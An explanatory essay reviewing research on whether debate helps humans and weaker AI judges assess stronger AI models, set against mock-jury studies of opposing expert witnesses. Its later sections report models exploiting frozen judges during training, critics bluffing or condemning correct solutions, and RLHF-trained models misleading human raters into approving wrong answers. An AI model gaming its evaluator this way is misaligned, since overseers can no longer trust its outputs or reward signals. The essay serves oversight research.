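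In the version with certain verification, some listeners answered wrongly or left a blank even though they knew that every statement was true. Afterwards, people who had behaved oddly said that they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. In an earlier experiment, Arthur Lupia and McCubbins paid people for predicting that an unseen coin had landed heads, however it had actually landed, and only 86 per cent predicted heads. Any experiment with human deciders will include some errors like these, which have nothing to do with the experts.

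### When jurors hear an opposing expert

In a mock-jury experiment published in 1996 by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel, people watched a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of one expert's testimony and the strength of that expert's credentials. When the testimony was simple, people relied mainly on its content, and credentials made little difference. When it was complicated, they found the expert more persuasive if the credentials were stronger.

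This is the same pattern as with easy and hard maths problems. People judged the argument when they could follow it, and otherwise relied on the expert's credentials. Goldman would point out that this isn't foolish, since credentials are some evidence of knowledge. But people who rely on them aren't assessing the testimony itself, which gives parties a reason to hire experts with impressive credentials and let them be hard to follow.

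Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera designed a 2008 experiment to distinguish jurors' ability to spot unsound research from a general doubt about experts. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied whether this expert's research was sound and how the prosecution responded. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who specifically addressed the first expert's methods.

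Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed its methods. If the opposing expert had made jurors more discerning, the testimony should have raised convictions most when the defence expert's research was flawed. Levett and Kovera concluded that it had instead made jurors sceptical of expert testimony in general. This is the outcome in the "general doubt" row of the opening table, and it counts against the Supreme Court's confidence in *Daubert* that contrary evidence will expose bad science. However, the result depends on the particular flaws and explanations that the researchers wrote, and jurors might notice a cruder mistake or understand a clearer explanation.

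In 2021, Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett tested different ways for a defence expert to respond to fingerprint evidence. About 1,700 adults eligible for jury service considered a mock trial in which the prosecution's expert linked the defendant to a fingerprint. Some also heard one of three defence experts. The first explained how fingerprint comparisons can go wrong in general, the second said that this print was unsuitable for comparison, and the third said that the defendant had not left it.

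All three experts weakened the prosecution's evidence, and the two who reached their own conclusions about the print weakened it more than the one who explained the risk of error. A defendant whose lawyer can afford an expert therefore has an advantage over the many defendants in Garrett's earlier study who had none. But if the defendant did leave the print, weakening the evidence moves jurors away from the truth. The result shows that jurors don't defer blindly to the first expert they hear, but not that they can tell a mistaken fingerprint match from a correct one. It is a little worrying that a rival conclusion moved them more than an explanation of the method's weaknesses did.

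The most encouraging result comes from *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), a small study of cross-examination. In it, 55 college students heard a civil trial in which one expert gave high-quality testimony and the other gave low-quality testimony. Half of the students also heard lawyers cross-examine both experts. The students gave verdicts and rated the experts both before and after deliberating in juries.

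After deliberating, the students' ratings of the defendant's responsibility moved towards the better expert's view. The shift was larger among students who scored low on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, especially when the students had not heard cross-examination. For these students, discussion may have partly substituted for cross-examination. Cross-examination worked by changing the students' ratings of the weaker expert, not the better one. This is consistent with discernment, because general doubt would have lowered the ratings of both experts.

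This is a single study of 55 people, and people who deliberate together influence each other. If the juries had six members, there were only about nine juries. The finding depends on deliberation, cross-examination and personality together, so it needs a much larger sample before anyone should rely on it. It also doesn't contradict Levett and Kovera, because their jurors read a reply from another expert, while these students heard a lawyer question the weak expert in person.

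### What mock trials cannot show

In a mock trial, researchers usually decide which expert is better by writing a flaw into one side's testimony, so that they can measure whether jurors notice it. The flaw has to be one the researchers understand and can describe, such as a missing control group. But Adams and Brandt may disagree about how much studies of rats reveal about people, and researchers would have no known right answer to score jurors against. Jurors' ability to notice a missing control group might not predict how well they would judge such a question. Even jurors who miss that flaw might judge well if the experts explained the issue clearly.

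Mock trials also differ from real ones in ways that could make real jurors either better or worse than mock jurors at telling which expert is right. Mock jurors may spend an hour on a case that would take weeks in court. They know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their decision, and many never deliberate. Real lawyers have months to prepare a cross-examination, which gives them more time to find an expert's mistakes, but also to find ways of making a good expert look bad.

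Boudreau and McCubbins used maths problems, which have known right answers, but their experts knew those answers for certain and had only a few short turns to argue. Real experts may both be sincere, and one may be wrong without knowing it. Neither a fine for lying nor a juror's skill at spotting liars would guard against that kind of error.

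## What happens when people and AI models judge debates

Experiments on AI debate also use questions with known answers, but the judge reads longer arguments than in the maths experiments, and the debaters often have to find the evidence themselves. In the simplest of these experiments, the debaters are skilled people or AI models with no special training in winning debates.

### A story the judge could not read

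Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies in 2023, when nobody had yet shown that debate helped people judge a realistic question. Their 19 participants all worked at New York University, and 12 were students on its debating team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test about short stories. Most people got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone who had unlimited time got them right. General knowledge helped little with science fiction, so judges nearly always started with close to 50 per cent confidence in each answer.

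The judge chose when to stop and received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50 per cent and stops at once scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who is 90 per cent sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who is 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4.

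| Condition | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant. In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50 per cent confidence at the start and ending the session there.

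With GPT-4, debate made no detectable difference, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that more skilled experts make consultancy worse and debate better. This rests on one comparison, between people and a 2023 model that also quoted much less of the story. But current models argue far better than GPT-4 did, so the human results are probably a better guide to how they would perform.

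The researchers also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict in the human sessions, and often found more than one. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest expert left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
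| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Having an opponent mostly solves the last problem, because the opponent has also read the story and wants the judge to see the missing passage. Some of the debate errors also look easy to fix, for example by making judges wait a round before deciding. Better debaters would leave out less evidence, but they would also be better at exploiting a judge's intuitions, and Michael and colleagues accept that only more experiments can show which effect is larger.

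In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from debate on questions from the same test, when debates lasted only one or two turns and judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Kenton and colleagues (2024) got mixed results with AI judges. When the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, the judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

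### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had no opinion about the stories beforehand. Jurors and AI users often start with opinions, so later experiments recorded what people believed before the debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, after three rounds of either a debate between two copies of the AI model GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancies.

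Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among people with mainstream views, who were 71.1 per cent accurate after debate and 55.9 per cent accurate after consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered this group's accuracy, by 7.5 points, while debate raised it by 6.9. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

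In October 2026, Carro and a larger team published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which includes 507 human judgments, each from a different person. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. In one debate, one side said the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other said the government had paid for research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

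The main comparison uses 92 people who each read one debate and 80 who each questioned one consultant:

| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57 → 73 |

The best evidence is how people changed their minds. After a debate, nearly five times as many people moved to the right answer as moved away from it. After a consultancy, the two numbers were almost equal, yet people's confidence rose more than it did after a debate.

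The final scores are less impressive. The debate group started well below 50 per cent, so it had more room to improve, and it ended with 53 right answers out of 92. Random guessing would produce a score at least that high about nine times in 100. Debate improved the group's accuracy, but not clearly beyond chance. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which could also be luck.

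The rules may have made lying harder than usual. Carro's team required the debater with the false statement to argue consistently from the false general belief. In the supersonic debate, the liar had to deny that supersonic airliners had ever worked, while the opponent could mention Concorde, which many readers will know. A debater free to choose its own lie would probably pick one that was easier to defend.

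### AI judges reading the same kind of debate

In training, AI models would do most of the judging. The same team tested eight of them, all weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. Without any special instructions, the five commercial models answered 85 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other three commercial models did not change significantly.

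The three small open-source models did worse after reading debates, though only one fell significantly. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Some of the decline came from a preference for whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 per cent when it came second. Showing every debate in both orders stops this preference from helping one side overall, but the verdicts still contain little information.

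The researchers told the models to hold a true or false general belief, so that the AI judges would start out wrong as often as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 then tended to move further towards the belief it was given. After debate, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with a false belief and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with a true one, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when given a false belief.

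These instructions are a poor imitation of a person's convictions. The model was supposed to answer from the assigned point of view but change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have done so only because it was following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

### Voting and discussion

Courts use juries partly because different people may make different mistakes. To see whether groups of debate judges would do better, Carro's team sorted 216 people who had read debates on their own into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 per cent, a difference of only two groups.

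Simple arithmetic explains why voting improved more than individuals did. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.47, this gives 46 per cent, and when *p* is 0.60, it gives 65 per cent. When *p* is near 0.5, any change in it changes the accuracy of a majority of three by about one and a half times as much. The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, so the groups should have improved by about 19.5 points, and they improved by 19.4. By the same arithmetic, a group does worse than its members when most of them are wrong.

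Discussion didn't make people more accurate. In chat rooms with a neutral coordinator, 63.0 per cent of participants were right after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after talking about it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Groups of one person and two AI models did slightly better after discussion, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Among AI judges, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, although the researchers counted as wrong the 4 per cent of panels that never agreed, which may explain much of the drop. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in mixed panels of seven, where different models played people of different backgrounds, but accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent in panels of seven copies of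 one model.

In the panels of seven copies, judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the majority's view 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for those who were wrong and outnumbered. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The researchers changed both the models and the backgrounds, so it isn't clear which change helped. But the results fit Goldman's point about experts who copy each other, since another copy of the same model is unlikely to catch a mistake the first one made.

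### A critic whose claims the judge checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed two features of earlier studies that might have made debate look more effective than it was. They hid nothing from the judge and did not make any debater defend an answer it thought was wrong. An AI model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, can agree or disagree, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues without a critic.

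The judges were scored with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 75 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43 per cent, because it never identifies a wrong one.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score from adding the critic's side | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked claims (without critic → with critic) |
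|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. For example, if the critic said that a program fails on a particular input, the judge would work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism.

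Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when both conditions hold. Five pairings are too few to establish this, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, which may be why they succeeded. Even so, developers could measure both conditions before they rely on a debate.

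Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often when there was a critic. One critique was enough, since removing all the later replies left 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, adding a second proposer instead of a critic did not close the gap.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for getting an independent check than for having two sides argue against each other. A critic who may agree with the proposer is more like the second expert a German judge can appoint than a party expert like Dr Brandt. Long exchanges might still be useful in training, but the experiment didn't test that.

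### Styles that appeal to known biases

Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric or style for only 8 per cent of the wrong verdicts in their debates, but their debaters weren't deliberately targeting the judges' biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which one side did target them, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. AI models argued over who had committed the crime in four detective stories. A model then rewrote one side's speeches to use anchoring, verbosity, fallacious reasoning or professional jargon, without changing the evidence in the story. In the final sample, 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit, earning an extra 50 cents if they were right.

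The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between a side's share of verdicts when it uses the style and its share when the opponent does. Suppose Ruth Keller's side and the company would otherwise each persuade 50 of 100 judges. Keller would win about 59 if only her side used such a style and about 41 if only the company did. Switching the style from the company's side to hers would therefore win her about 17 more judges, whether or not the solvent harmed her.

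The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the results don't show which style had the largest effect. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from unusually promising examples. This selection is partly realistic, because training would also favour whatever worked on the judge.

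The study doesn't show that debate is more vulnerable to these styles than consultancy is. Nobody read a lone advocate who used them, so having an opponent may have reduced their effect. The two sides also never used them at the same time, as they might if both debaters had the same training.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because that side always went first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The two mysteries where it went first may just have been easier.

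Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side had used a biased style. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, while the others chose it 63 per cent of the time. Spotting the style may have protected them, but they answered the question about style after giving their verdict, and people may be readier to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Directing judges towards physical evidence may help, but nobody has yet tested that.

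### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared debate with. A consultant who is wrong half the time is easier to beat than an ordinary model whose answer people can simply accept. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, people who could talk to it 69 per cent, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer 73 per cent. The arguments may have helped a little, but people still did no better than they would have by always agreeing with the model.

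The results also depend on whether information is hidden from the judge. Judges who haven't read a story can learn something from any accurate quotation, even if they are bad at weighing arguments. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, including in experiments by Khan and colleagues. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from getting evidence to the judge.

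A judge's existing beliefs limit how much debate can add. The commercial models in the October study already knew most of the answers. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent after debate, while those who began with a true one improved from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Both groups were too small for either result to be significant on its own, and people who start lower have more room to improve.

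The gap in ability between judge and debaters also seems to matter. A judge who is as good as the critic has little to learn from it, and a very weak judge can't check what it says. Carro's team suggest that debate works best between these extremes, but they call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that contests of persuasion need a highly capable judge. It proposes that the models cooperate instead, reducing their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check.

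General doubt about experts can't raise accuracy when the judge sees both sides' answers and one of them is right. The gains from debate in Michael and colleagues' experiment must therefore come from something more selective. Levett and Kovera found that reading an opposing expert's testimony only made mock jurors more doubtful of experts in general. Boudreau and McCubbins found that exchanges of reasons helped people most on the easier maths problems, where they could follow the solution. These results may mean that an opponent makes people better at judging arguments, provided they can check at least part of what the opponent says. Or the opponent may merely bring them evidence, which a neutral expert could have done just as well.

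One experiment could decide between these readings. Researchers would take questions about long documents, have debaters argue them with verified quotations, and assign judges at random to one of four conditions:

1. The judge reads the whole debate.
2. The judge reads only the quotations that the debaters chose.
3. The judge reads the debate without its quotations.
4. The judge reads a report of the same length, with quotations, from a model with instructions to present the evidence fairly.

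If judges do as well with the quotations alone as with the whole debate, the arguments aren't improving their accuracy. The contest is helping if judges do better with the whole debate than with either the quotations or the fair report. Detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy would take about 350 judges in each condition, roughly four times as many as read debates alone in the October study's main comparison. The researchers would also need to record how often the model that wrote the fair report was right on its own, since judges might do well with the report simply because it favours the correct answer.

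## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Experiments with untrained debaters show how accurate a judge's verdicts are before training. Irving and colleagues propose then training the debaters to win. This might make verdicts more accurate, because better debaters find more of each other's errors, or less accurate, because the debaters learn which mistakes their judge makes. Winning by using a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called *judge exploitation*, or judge hacking. An experiment with a fixed set of debaters can't show which will happen, since it measures accuracy only once. Elasky and colleagues, for example, put the effects of training outside the scope of their study.

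A lawyer's career is also a poor guide, because the jury changes with every case and few jurors explain their verdicts. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training run that cost roughly $250 and had 512 debates at each of 100 steps, or about 51,000 debates, all with the same judge. Unlike a lawyer, a debater in training can also give two different speeches at the same point in the same debate. Training plays both out and reinforces whichever one left the judge more convinced.

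### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive without training them. They used stories from the same reading test as Michael and colleagues, and the judge again could not read the stories. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge.

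The researchers then ran a tournament and gave the debaters chess-style ratings. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the more it gained from having the right answer, so judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. This also held for AI judges that had played no part in selecting the arguments. Consultants showed the opposite pattern. Selection helped them most when they were defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate.

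With strong selection, AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time after debates and 54 per cent after consultancies. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 78 per cent.

The judges could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without such checks, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Selection is also a limited substitute for training, because it can only choose among arguments that the model already writes fairly often, while training can make a rare kind of argument common.

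### Early attempts at training

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports on debaters trained at the AI company Anthropic. Training made them more convincing, but the judge's accuracy was not strongly linked to their skill. The judge was less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success with a small open model. The judge was a stronger model that they had tuned to imitate human judges. They rewarded debaters according to the judge's confidence in their answers, and never told them which answers were right. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained consultants instead, the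 judge accepted their answers more often but became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also separated what an opponent contributes. The figures are averages over debaters and consultants at different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
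| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge hearing and comparing both sides. Letting the debaters respond to each other added at most two points, and one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. So these debaters did not help the judge mainly by refuting errors, which is how Irving and colleagues expected debate to work.

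By the end of training, debaters used more evidence, quoting almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants seemed to quote less, and they repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over almost perfectly to another AI judge (their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98), while the consultants' carried over much less well (0.51). This suggests the consultants had learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

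### Approval without an opponent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied single models trained to earn approval. The reward came from automatic stand-ins for human ratings. People then checked the results, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was barely more often correct. The models had become better at defending their mistakes. In one version of the reading test, people approved 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent after. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

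In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software in the reading experiments had cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The model that provided the reward did not see the story at all. When the researchers repeated one version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy fell a lot, but the original pattern did not return, so the choice of model or instructions must have mattered too.

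Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in practice and that real raters don't have time to read long documents either. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human ratings. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming experiment, where about 30 per cent of the task descriptions were cut short, but they doubted that this explained most of the result. The reading experiments show what can happen when neither the model nor the rater can check the facts. They are weak evidence about ordinary training, and the programming result is more convincing.

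*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes similar exploitation in a model that trained on maths problems using its own verdicts as the reward.

### A critic, a generator and a judge that never changes

Arnesen and colleagues trained models both with and without an opponent, but they assigned the answers and measured how often the judge picked the right one. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model work out its own answers and tested whether training with an opponent made those answers more accurate. Their paper appeared in August. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model's verdicts provide the reward.) Each round of training went as follows:

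1. A model acting as the *generator* solved a competition mathematics problem and gave a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as the *critic*, read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. A weaker model acted as judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
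5. Training adjusted the model in both roles. The judge was *frozen*, meaning that it never learned anything.

The researchers had the right answers but, in debate training, used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training that used the right answers as the reward. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

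| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the right answers, but the gain was only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's peak was truly higher than the peak without a critic. They admit this figure is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

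The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, its accuracy stayed near the peak. A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

To find out what had happened to the judge, the researchers tracked its *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. If the judge approves *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

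(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

Suppose 70 solutions out of 100 are right. At first the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for a coefficient of 0.69. After more training, the generator still gets 70 right, but the judge now approves 68 of those and 24 of the wrong ones. The generator's reward rises from 69 to 92 per cent, while the coefficient falls to 0.29.

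These numbers are invented, but the judge did decline in this way without a critic. The generator learned to write text aimed at the judge instead of the problem, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the coefficient stayed steady for much longer.

The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate used in training without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so slower learning may explain part of the delay. Training without a critic at the same lower rate would show how much. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate protected the judge.

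They also tested whether the generator should be able to reply to the critique. In early experiments with the standard judge, a reply made no difference. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a critique was better than none, and a critique with a reply was better still. The reply raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the standard judge and no reply. But the critic often bluffed, and the generator answered with accusations and emphatic formatting.

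### Why the critic had to be brief

Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

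The limit also restricts honest criticism. In 150 words, or about a minute of reading aloud, a critic can point out an arithmetic mistake, but perhaps can't explain why an estimate of Keller's exposure depends on a doubtful assumption about the workshop's ventilation. The three limits gave similar results, although critics with 150 words were more aggressive. It isn't clear how much longer critiques could get before the judge became unreliable.

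The critic also always earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In most runs, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because of this incentive. Similarly, when the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy.

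Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic. They want the generator's first answer to survive the strongest possible attack, because developers would keep only that answer after training. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But they acknowledge that their critic fell short of this comparison, since it mixed real objections with shouting in capital letters.

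Another concern is that the critic and the generator are the same model, so training that rewards bluffing in one role might make the model less honest in the other. The generator's solutions did not show the exploitation that appeared without a critic, but the researchers have not yet studied effects on deception more broadly.

### Better answers before a worse judge

Wells and colleagues used a similar design on easier mathematics problems, and the model that proposed solutions also became more accurate. With a weak judge, the model did better with a critic than without one, but not as well as when it was rewarded based on the correct answers. But when both sides spoke twice, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps.

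This time the judge mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then argued against it in its final statement. The same tactics took longer to mislead a stronger judge.

A model can improve while its judge gets worse, probably because training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90 per cent of right solutions and 98 per cent of wrong ones. A right solution then scores 0.10 on average and a wrong one 0.02, so training still favours right solutions. If the critic became skilled enough to get both rejected equally often, the model could no longer learn anything about mathematics from the verdicts.

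Wells and colleagues blame the fact that, under their rules, the critic always gained from a rejection and always had the last word. Neither can explain why the two studies got different results, because both were also true of Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, but the studies' setups differed in several other ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave the model much to learn | Mostly within the model's ability already |
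| Length of a critique | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Judge | A smaller model from the same family as the debaters | A much smaller model from another family, or a copy of the debaters' model |
| Evidence shown | Four runs with a critic and three without | One run of each kind |
| Judge's reliability | Steady for much longer than without a critic | Fell, mostly because the judge rejected right solutions |

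Kenton and colleagues emphasise the easier problems. If solutions are usually right, an honest critic has little to criticise, and misleading becomes the easiest way to win. The length of the critiques seems at least as important, because Kenton's critic dominated when its critiques had no length limit. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit and no other changes would test this. They warn against reading too much into their results, since they put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

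### Does the critic need to learn?

If an untrained critic protected the judge as well as a trained one, developers could avoid teaching a model to attack everything. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that it could. Like Khan and colleagues, the group selected persuasive arguments instead of training debaters. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that a weak judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought almost no further benefit.

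In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, by contrast, a frozen critic did no better than having none. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment selected among solutions to one problem at a time, so a trick that worked on one problem did not carry over to the next, whereas in training it does. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to please the judge generalised to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem while each problem needs different mathematics. A frozen critic can't adapt when the generator finds such a trick. But Arcadia Alignment's main tests used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from better critics.

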